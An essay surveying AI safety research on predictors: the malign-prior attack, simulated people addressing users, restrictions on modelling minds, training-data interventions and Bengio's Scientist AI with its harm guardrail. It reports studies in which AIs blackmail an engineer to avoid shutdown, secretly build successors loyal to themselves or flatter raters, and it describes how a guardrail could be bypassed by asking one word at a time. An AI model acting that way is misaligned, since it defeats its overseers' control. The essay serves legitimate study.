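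Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to estimate a rough lower bound on the length of such a program. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most favourable programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for which cell to read and when, and settles on a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The estimate for the starting pattern is little more than a guess, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program.

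### Is the detour really shorter?

The fifth step needs the most support. The inhabitants have to pick out our camera's data by luck, and a one-in-a-million chance lowers their program's prior weight as much as 20 extra bits of length would. Their only advantage is that they ignore all the places where nobody makes important decisions, whereas an honest program has to find the camera among all possible places. The lengths in the table are invented to show what the argument requires.

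| Program | What it must specify | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Our universe (300), the camera's place in it (400) | 700 |
| Inhabitants of another universe | Their universe (130), where to read it (50), the luck of picking our camera (500) | 680 |
| Important places, chosen directly | What makes a place important ($d$), the luck of picking our camera (500) | 500 + $d$ |

With these numbers, looking only at important places saves 200 bits, and the inhabitants who do the looking add 180. Their program is therefore 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has about a million times the weight and will dominate the predictions.

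The third row is the objection that Cohen and Hutter (2025) make in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A program could pick a place by drawing directly from whatever distribution the inhabitants use, without simulating the inhabitants. In the table, this program is the shortest if $d$ is below 180. It makes the same saving, and it contains nobody who might want to change the output. Cohen and Hutter think it is much simpler than a program with inhabitants, who must be both intelligent and willing to spend resources on a plan whose results they will never see. They add that if the program with inhabitants were shorter, we ought to believe that such beings are supplying our own experiences.

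Christiano answers that a direct program would have to describe the prior within the prior itself to identify who is using it, and that this takes far more bits than describing a simple universe where intelligence evolves. Cohen replied that the inhabitants face the same overhead. Nobody has worked out $d$, so both positions rest on intuition. Xu estimates that the inhabitants can make their predictions a billion to a trillion times as likely by ignoring unimportant decisions and people whose version of the prior doesn't favour the inhabitants' universe. That saves 30 to 40 bits, much less than the 128 bits for the universe itself. Most of the saving would have to come from ignoring places where nobody uses the prior.

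Cohen had raised a different objection four years earlier, in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). The inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program prints, or whether a given event there prints a 0 or a 1. In one small machine he considers, there are $3^{80}$ possible sets of printing rules, so guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. The inhabitants could infer only that the output so far has matched somebody's data, because otherwise they would no longer be running. If they sabotaged the output, they would stop running too.

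Christiano replied that the civilisations needn't guess right the first time, because they could write the same message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in the universe and in a quadrillion cameras, all at once. The output of an ordinary camera on Earth is also an odd thing for a program to print, and nobody designed it to be easy to find. Civilisations could also save resources by carrying out a plan with a probability of only 1%, for a penalty of just 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents don't toss a coin and then act as if they were certain of the answer. Both agreed that, mathematically, no guess about the printing rules can beat the true odds, but they disagreed about whether those odds favour a deliberate signal over a random camera.

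### Predictors that people could build

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, and nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that this undermines the attack. The inhabitants live inside a computer program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the real prior. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and theirs is extremely slow. If the approximation includes their own program, they would be simulating themselves, and the simulation would always run behind them. By the time they learned from it which of their actions the program printed, they would have taken that action long ago.

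One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and use that guess, without simulating the whole government. This seems right for broad influence, such as making one's moral views conspicuous, but it is less convincing for changing a particular forecast on a particular day.

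The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the inhabitants would look for people whose version of the prior uses a language in which the inhabitants' universe has a short program. Different versions of the prior are usually expected to come to agree as data accumulate, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always do so. People who use an approximation therefore can't assume that more data will make up for an unlucky choice of language.

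A "speed prior" penalises slow programs by adding the logarithm of their running time to their length. The inhabitants' 20-bit advantage in the table would disappear if their program took a million times as long as the honest one. But Xu reports a reply by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may search for a second program and run the first adequate one it finds, because looking for an efficient one would take longer. The second program could then spend time on its own goals.

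Another remedy is to let precise historical data determine which version of the prior the predictor uses. The inhabitants would have to simulate that history to know whether the chosen version favoured their universe. An attack would then take more computation, but inhabitants of a universe with enough computing power could still carry it out.

A reviewer of Xu's post thinks these remedies don't address the cause. In the reviewer's view, the attack threatens any AI that favours simple explanations, can reason about what kinds of universe exist, and is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses describe its own inputs rather than a world that contains it. Wyeth, a former sceptic, changed his mind partly for this reason. Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer, so its own position is improbable under its assumptions, and a universe full of simulators explains that position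 well. Building an AI that models itself as part of the world wouldn't protect it from Yudkowsky's attack, though, because his first condition is that the AI does so.

Even so, Wyeth's best guess is that the prior isn't malign in practice. For the attack to work, the attacking universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have a lot of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival attackers. Our own universe must be computable, and a predictor in it must be able to reason about the attackers. Each requirement is plausible, but the argument needs all of them. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is possibly, but not likely, correct for the advanced AIs that people will build.

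### Simulated people who discover their situation

Even a single simulated person could cause trouble. Suppose a user asks a predictor what a safety researcher would write after a disaster had destroyed the world's chip factories, and the predictor answers by simulating a researcher in enough detail that she can think about her own situation. She knows that people ask predictors about such disasters. If they have run a thousand of these simulations, and the disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of really happening, then the odds are ten million to one that she is simulated, counting every copy equally. The less likely the disaster in the user's question, the easier it is for her to guess that she is in a simulation.

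She may then stop doing research and write to the user instead, perhaps to ask for more time or to argue for something she wants. Cohen's objection doesn't apply to her, because she can guess that the user will read the paper she is writing. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post gives a similar example. If our universe had a centre, we could fly there and leave a plaque that read "the answer to all your questions is Spongebob". Anyone who simulated our universe to see what was at its centre would find our message.

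A more accurate predictor wouldn't solve this problem. A real researcher after a real disaster would have the same evidence and might also conclude that she was in a simulation, so a perfect forecast of her paper would include whatever she wrote to her imagined readers. Asking the predictor about ordinary circumstances helps somewhat. If it runs a thousand simulations of a situation that is sure to occur, the odds that a researcher in that situation is simulated fall to a thousand to one.

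A language model can also produce such a message without simulating anyone in detail, since fiction contains many characters who discover that their world isn't real. A user can't easily tell whether the model ran a detailed simulation. In either case, the message comes from an imitation of a person, which would probably be less persuasive than a superintelligence.

It is also unclear how many people would act on the discovery. One commenter on Xu's post argued that concrete things usually motivate people more than abstract hypotheses do. The commenter was confident that no argument about other universes could persuade them personally to stab a family member. Another replied that people already do counterintuitive things because they believe a god will send them to heaven or hell.

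## Restricting which minds a predictor may model

The simulated researcher could write to the user only because the predictor had modelled her in enough detail for her to work out where she was. A cruder model of her would not have worked this out, and a predictor that never modelled distant superintelligences would be immune to their threats. Yudkowsky's proposed "behaviorist genie" is based on this idea of restricting how an AI models other minds. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who studied what people do without theorising about their inner lives.

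### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. An approved model might represent shoppers as buying less when prices rise, for example, but leave out what they believe. The restriction has five aims:

1. The AI shouldn't create conscious beings when it models people.
2. It shouldn't model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations.
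3. It shouldn't be able to manipulate its programmers.
4. Its own internal processes shouldn't contain conscious beings.
5. It should find it harder to improve itself, because it would understand less about minds, including its own.

One of the two designs Yudkowsky considered is an AI that detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. The detector would have to be reliable, and the AI's restrictions would have to survive any changes it made to itself.

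The other is an AI that can't improve itself, built from algorithms its engineers understand, with little capacity for modelling people. Its overseers could approve each new subject before the AI models it. That would take constant vigilance. If the AI were to model people in a new setting every second and each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at all times.

### A forecast of steel prices

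Nobody has seen any aliens, so an AI can probably leave them out of its world model without making the rest less accurate. People are harder to exclude because they affect almost everything an AI might forecast.

A forecast of the price of steel can depend on a person's motives as well as on ore, furnaces and shipping. Suppose steel costs €700 a tonne and will rise to €800 if the trade minister imposes a tariff. Ministers did so in two of the past twenty years, so a predictor that may only count past cases puts the chance at 10% and forecasts €710. But this minister has promised a tariff to steelworkers whose votes she needs next month. A predictor that can represent her wish for re-election might put the chance at 60% and forecast €760.

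Now suppose the restricted predictor can see share prices. Steelmakers' shares have jumped, and in the past a jump of that size usually came before a €60 rise in the price of steel. The predictor therefore also forecasts €760, without modelling the minister. But the shares rose because traders had worked out what she would do. If somebody then asks the predictor to forecast the share prices, the most accurate method will be to represent what the traders know and expect. A rule against modelling politicians wouldn't prevent this, and a rule against modelling anything that people influence would forbid the steel forecast.

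Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

### Would a safe AI need this restriction?

Christiano objected to the proposal in a comment, saying he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought it would take a very well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every other reasonable approach. The loss is smaller for an AI that designs alloys than for one that predicts elections or markets, where the restriction excludes most of what the AI has to model. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood only material objects and technology could still achieve something decisive.

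Christiano also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He saw an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people as a sign that something is deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

Kumar and Garrabrant give a partial answer, which is that the restriction could protect people from mistakes they haven't found. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. People inspect the design and approve it if it looks good. Suppose half of all designs are good and 90% of the good ones look good. If the AI knows nothing about people, perhaps only 10% of its bad designs will look good, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, perhaps 80% of its bad designs will look good, and the chance falls to

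$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI's ignorance of its inspectors makes their approval more informative. Ignorance also limits the damage from programming errors, because a small fault is enough to make an AI with a good psychological model of its users start manipulating them.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to tell an AI what to do if it doesn't understand people. Their argument also works better for engineering than for forecasting. People can trust a transit design more if its designer knew nothing about them, but they have no reason to trust a predictor that knows nothing about ministers to forecast a minister's decision.

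### Models that might be people

The restriction also has a moral purpose, which is to prevent "mindcrime". This is Bostrom's term for harm that an AI does simply by computing, for example if its calculations contain beings that suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares predicting a person to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, weight and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. Similarly, the more accurately an AI predicts a person, the more its calculations may resemble that person's thinking. At some point the model might be conscious, and its suffering could matter even if it isn't the person it predicts, or even human.

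In an early post on the problem, Yudkowsky points out that an accurate model of him would have to predict what he says about consciousness. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reasons he does. A predictor also tests many hypotheses and discards most of them. With a thousand hypotheses about each of eight billion people, it would run eight trillion models, and if those models were people, deleting most of them would kill trillions.

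Even ordinary tasks can involve modelling a person. According to Arbital, reading the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. Conscious beings could also arise when an AI imagines alien civilisations or considers possible future versions of itself, or if some of its own components worked best as conscious agents.

An efficient predictor might never simulate any particular person. It could represent a trader by a range of probabilities, much as an economist represents an industry by a supply curve. Arbital concedes that an advanced AI might usually work this way, but argues that the resulting model could still be detailed enough to be conscious. A supply curve surely isn't conscious, but nobody knows where consciousness begins between that and a working copy of a brain.

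### A test for "not a person"

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test $T$ that examines a program $\pi$ before the AI runs it. The test has only two possible results, "not a person" and "don't know", and must satisfy

$$T(\pi) = \text{"not a person"} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ contains no person}$$

The test must never clear a program that contains a person, but it may return "don't know" for one that doesn't, such as a pocket calculator. This is easier than defining consciousness, because it requires only some features that guarantee consciousness is absent. The test must also clear enough programs to build a useful AI. *Nonperson predicate* notes that without this requirement, a test that cleared only rocks would be enough.

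Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did more than this. Apart from the philosophical confusion, one obstacle is that apparently harmless kinds of program can contain almost anything. For example, a simulation of gravity with enough orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. An AI under pressure to predict people accurately would also tend to find whatever the test had missed. If the test blocks the obvious ways to model a person, the next best model may still be a person, in a form the test doesn't recognize. Running a program and asking it whether it is conscious wouldn't work either, because if the answer is yes, the harm has already begun.

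Yudkowsky feared that an AI working out the test for itself would have to simulate people to learn what they mean by a person. Christiano replied that a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences, and that the AI could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them. He thought an AI that was powerful enough to be dangerous but couldn't reason like this would be a catastrophe for other reasons. They didn't settle the matter. Christiano's answer seems adequate for obvious cases, such as a full simulation of somebody's brain, but he didn't explain how anyone would judge the doubtful ones.

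Some philosophers say that artificial minds could matter morally. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that some possible AIs would deserve about as much moral consideration as people do. This conclusion is deliberately modest, but the paper notes that someone who saw no relevant difference between people and beings in simulated worlds could extend it to those beings. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think some digital minds might have moral status, though ordinary human norms wouldn't always suit them.

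A writer on Arbital once complained that nobody outside two research institutes discussed mindcrime. Kumar, who worked at the AI developer DeepMind, and Garrabrant later listed mindcrime among their reasons for avoiding models of people.

A language model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in the text that developers train on. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, but is common in post-training data. In the Pile, "I don't have time" is 96 times as common as "I don't have feelings". A model's completion of "I don't have" may therefore reflect what people usually write after that phrase. A simulated person's claim to be conscious is also poor evidence, since a predictor could copy the claim from text.

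### Changing what a model reads about AIs

Nobody has built a behaviorist genie, but researchers have tried the much milder restriction of changing the text about AIs that language models are trained on. The concern is that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AIs, then told that it is an AI, may predict treachery and act accordingly. Removing text written by AIs is a different measure, meant to make a predictor assume human authors.

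In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training. The added documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in the questions drawn from a textbook.

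| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text changed the models' choices, but the filter took out nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the result doesn't show that descriptions of misbehaviour caused the difference. Adding more of those descriptions had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. After post-training, the model trained on the extra descriptions behaved better than the ordinary one.

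Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and the benefit lasted through post-training. When both post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it, so the best-behaved model was trained on a good deal of text about misbehaviour.

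In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Removing harmful text of all kinds did not improve the models' choices in moral dilemmas involving AI. Adding short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the documents improved them, but only if the reflections appeared from the start of training. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them in the last tenth of training. The two teams used different texts and tests, so it is hard to say which result is more general.

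### Results in larger models

Results on larger models are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, but got no safety training. On questions like those in the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

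Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success at Anthropic. They trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the gains from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers, which may explain some of the difference.

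The documents seem to matter most when later training leaves a model's motives open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the text they had trained on beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how fragile this effect can be in models with up to 110 billion parameters. Their models chose ships for trading voyages. One model trained first on 190 million tokens of text, including documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, it did so only 13% of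 the time, though it could still recall the charter's rules and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

### What a predictor loses

Tice and colleagues' filtered model did about as well as the ordinary one on seven standard tests, averaging 48% against 49%. Adding good examples lowered the average to between 45% and 47%. But these tests cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, not how AIs behave.

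Filtering may have a drawback. When Tice and colleagues asked the models to answer personality questions as an AI, the filtered model answered more randomly than the ordinary model and chose manipulative or callous answers more often. They think it had probably learned little about how an AI should behave. They also suspect that it had learned little about why a deceptive AI might do harm, but they didn't test this.

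Documents written to improve a model's conduct can also make it a worse predictor. When a model answers the two-choice questions, it is in effect predicting what an AI assistant would do. A developer who wants a well-behaved assistant will be pleased if the rate of bad choices falls from 45% to 9%. But a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier's AI will hide a defect needs the true rate, and the documents will lower the model's forecast of bad behavior whatever the true rate is.

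It may be possible to change how a model behaves without changing what it expects of other AIs. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Safety training had apparently changed the Claude character more than the model's expectations of AIs in general. But none of these experiments compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predict the recorded behaviour of deceptive AIs or distinguish them from honest ones, so how much filtering weakens a predictor remains unmeasured.

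## Training a predictor to describe goals without adopting them

Developers could keep all the text about AIs in the training data and train the predictor to explain a deceiver's words instead of imitating them. This is the idea behind the Scientist AI, a design from the non-profit laboratory LawZero. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025.

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, blames much of the misbehaviour of current AI agents on how developers train them. In pretraining, models imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever raters approve of, and a model can win their approval by flattering or deceiving them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends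 on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world). They want a very intelligent system with few affordances and no goals of its own.

The system's core is the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements written in ordinary language. It should be able to forecast lies, plots and the effects of its own answers without choosing answers to bring about those effects. Bengio and colleagues describe what each part of the system must achieve, but they don't give a complete method for building it.

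### Who said it, and whether it is true

Suppose a company issues a press release saying that its home battery can't overheat, although its engineers know that it can. An ordinary language model would train on the sentence as written. The Scientist AI would first rewrite it as a communication act, a record that the company made this claim in a press release on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else, including greetings and opinions about the best colour, becomes a record of somebody saying something. Lu and Bengio (2026) give a similar example in *AI Safety*, in which a company states that its product is safe.

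The rewritten record is true whether or not the battery overheats. The battery's safety becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor can't observe and has to estimate. Whenever a record contains a claim, training must include the truth of that claim among the possible reasons somebody made it.

Say the Predictor starts out 80% sure that the battery is safe. The maker of a safe battery would issue this press release with probability 95%, and the maker of a faulty one with probability 85%. The probability that the battery is safe becomes

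$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.85} \approx 82\%$$

so the press release hardly matters. A hundred websites that copy it add almost nothing, since they would have copied it either way. Then an independent laboratory measures a dangerously high temperature, which would happen with 2% of safe batteries and 50% of faulty ones. The probability that the battery is safe falls to 15%.

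The Predictor might still give a 90% chance that the company will call the battery safe again next month. For that, it has to represent the company's motive for lying, but the motive doesn't raise the 15%. A language model that simulates the company's spokesman would only show what the spokesman is likely to say.

One objection is that, outside science, nearly all text consists of claims, so the Predictor may never learn to answer questions about facts. Bengio and colleagues reply that every claim in the data gives it practice, because it has to estimate whether the claim is true. They also expect the Predictor to favor facts as explanations, because one fact can account for many statements by different people.

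This is convincing for batteries, which people can measure, but less so for a minister's intentions, where almost all the evidence is what people say. A variable that means "most people would call her honest" might fit that evidence about as well as one that means "she is honest". Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption to test, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact. They do not promise convergence to the truth on moral questions.

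### A posterior over everything

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean that the Predictor reports its best approximation of this posterior. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

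The buyer in the supplier example was misled because "overstretched" wasn't on the list of types. In principle that can't happen here, since the causal models include anything a program can express. But no computer can go through them all, so a second trained component, the Explainer, suggests a few latent statements for each question. For the press release these might be "the battery has a faulty sensor", "the company knew" and "a recall would bankrupt the company". The Predictor estimates how likely they are and can average its answer over several such sets. If the Explainer never suggests the right explanation, the Predictor may be misled as the buyer was.

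Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to avoid unjustified confidence. With a tolerance of 10%, it fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes most of what one would want it to show, because it takes for granted that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

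### No stake in the outcome

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Developers must therefore set the training data in advance, and they cannot choose between two saved versions by comparing how well each did in use. If the battery company recalls its product because of a forecast, a later training run can include the recall as an ordinary record.

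An example in the paper shows why rewarding accuracy isn't enough. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds. If the forecast is a 60% chance of a rise, the chance is 60%, and the same goes for any forecast from 25% to 75%. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, which would turn the 60% into 40%.) A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 5 could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

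A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer a value towards 5, because nothing in its prior distinguishes up from down. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a rise when the value is −3, it must forecast a 25% chance of a rise at +3, whereas steering towards 5 requires forecasting 75% at both. The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which requires a likely rise at −3 and an equally likely fall at +3, so the protection depends on whether the target breaks the symmetry.

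Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, since any half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. They admit that the symmetry is hard to check from outside, and they haven't worked out exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

The design doesn't need erasure events, because its forecasts are meant to describe a world in which people read them. Developers train the Predictor to answer questions of the form "what happens if the system announces $q$?", and ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, searches for a $q$ that would come true if announced. In the bank run, both 5% and 98% would come true. The scaffold could then choose 5% as the less harmful forecast, using a rule that people can inspect. If the answer were set-valued, as Heitzig proposes, the scaffold would have nothing to choose.

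### Withholding harmful answers

Before releasing an answer, the system asks the Predictor how much the release would add to the risk of some harm $H$ that the designers have specified. It measures the increase in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

$Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, and a decrease counts as zero. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system gives no answer. The table applies this to the battery. There, $H$ is a fatal battery fire within a year, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the probabilities are invented.

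| What the system would release | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast that the battery will probably overheat | 2% | 1% | 0 | Release |
| The company's likely next press release | 2% | 6% | 1.14 | Withhold |
| The same press release, with its effect underestimated | 2% | 2.5% | 0.23 | Release |

The table includes the press release because an accurate prediction of what a manipulator would write is still manipulative text. Labelling it as a prediction might make readers more cautious, but anyone can remove the label.

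The Predictor gives only probabilities, but Bengio and colleagues point out that one can recover ordinary next-word prediction from them. A user could therefore reconstruct the press release by asking about one word at a time. If the whole text has 300 words and adds 1.14 to the log-odds, each word adds about 0.004 on average, and every answer could pass the check. They acknowledge that individually acceptable answers may add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest a budget for the total, but leave the details to future work.

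The same check can screen the actions of other AIs. Lu and Bengio describe an AI agent that proposes a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with limits set in advance.

### The safety theorem

Even with no reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. This limit covers the whole period of use, while $\alpha$ covers a single answer.

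They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior. Two quantities then matter. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

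For example, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the risk is at most 0.1%. The proof is only a few lines long, but the claim that both numbers are small needs defending.

The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, with 100 risky replies to each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

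The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors are unlikely to be close to independent. A Predictor that hasn't learned that flattery can harm lonely people might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 had this flaw and was dangerous because of it, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.0001, and with a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000, the theorem would then allow a 10% risk. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, and that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

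Their argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Since nothing in training depends on whether a Predictor causes harm, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence, perhaps because they share some feature that does affect training. This seems right, and it removes one important reason for training to find dangerous Predictors, but it doesn't show how large the coincidences can be.

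Nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The paper also contains a weaker result that doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$. If training converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is safe in the limit.

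### Objections and replies

Hudson's worry about models that search for the best-scoring forecast applies here too. A very capable Predictor might develop a hidden goal that training never rewarded, such as making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that pursuing such a goal in a harmful way would require the same coordinated errors, which they have argued are rare. This reply depends on the strength of the argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$.

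Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it actually believes. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the probabilities of those reasons feed into the final answer, so a made-up justification should conflict with the Predictor's other beliefs. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check doesn't cover beliefs the network can't express in language.

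Another difficulty is that a prior that favours short descriptions might give weight to hypotheses in which a hidden malicious agent produces the data, as the Solomonoff prior might. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor would reveal such a hypothesis when asked to explain the data. It would also predict that the agent would do harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

That answer works less well against an agent that wants a harmful action to look safe. In the territorial dispute with the aliens, a guardrail that shared the oracle's beliefs would classify a forecast that favoured giving in as harmless. The theorem wouldn't help either, because its measure of danger depends on the posterior's own beliefs.

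*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. A related worry, that any oracle becomes an agent once people act on its answers, seems too strong. An agent selects its outputs to bring about a result, so it would choose different outputs if its readers would react differently. An honest forecast of what a given action would cause doesn't depend on who will take that action (self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception). The worry is stronger if people ask the oracle for the code that a robot should run and install whatever it returns.

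### Sources that write for the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. They think this would be difficult, particularly after contextualisation, and leave it outside their analysis. But companies and governments already choose what to publish with their readers in mind, and they would have more reason to do so if millions of people relied on one Predictor.

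Contextualisation works well against a plain lie, such as the press release, but selectively reported truths are harder to handle. Suppose the battery company runs twenty tests, each of which a safe battery passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 40% of the time. It publishes three passes, with data that anybody can verify, and doesn't report the other results. If we ignore this selection, three passes multiply the odds that the battery is safe by $(0.95/0.4)^3 \approx 13$, and the probability rises from 15% to 71%. But a faulty battery would pass at least three of twenty tests 99.6% of the time, so the published results provide almost no evidence that the battery is safe.

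The mathematics can handle this, because it includes variables for how each record came to be in the data. But the Predictor would still have to work out that there were seventeen other tests, which the company has a strong reason to hide. If it doesn't, its 71% is an honest mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. A Predictor that exactly matched a posterior based on misleading data would count as safe, provided that releasing its answers posed little danger according to that posterior.

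The theorem also doesn't cover misuse. For example, the company could ask which of ten slogans would best reassure worried customers, and the Predictor could answer truthfully. Whether the guardrail blocked the answer would depend on how the designers had defined $H$.

The design does help with hostile authors. A user who has a predicted research paper can ask how likely its method is to work and how likely it is that a malign AI wrote it. An ordinary language model gives no answer to these questions apart from predicting what people might say about the paper. If the text itself is manipulative, though, the user would need to ask before reading it.

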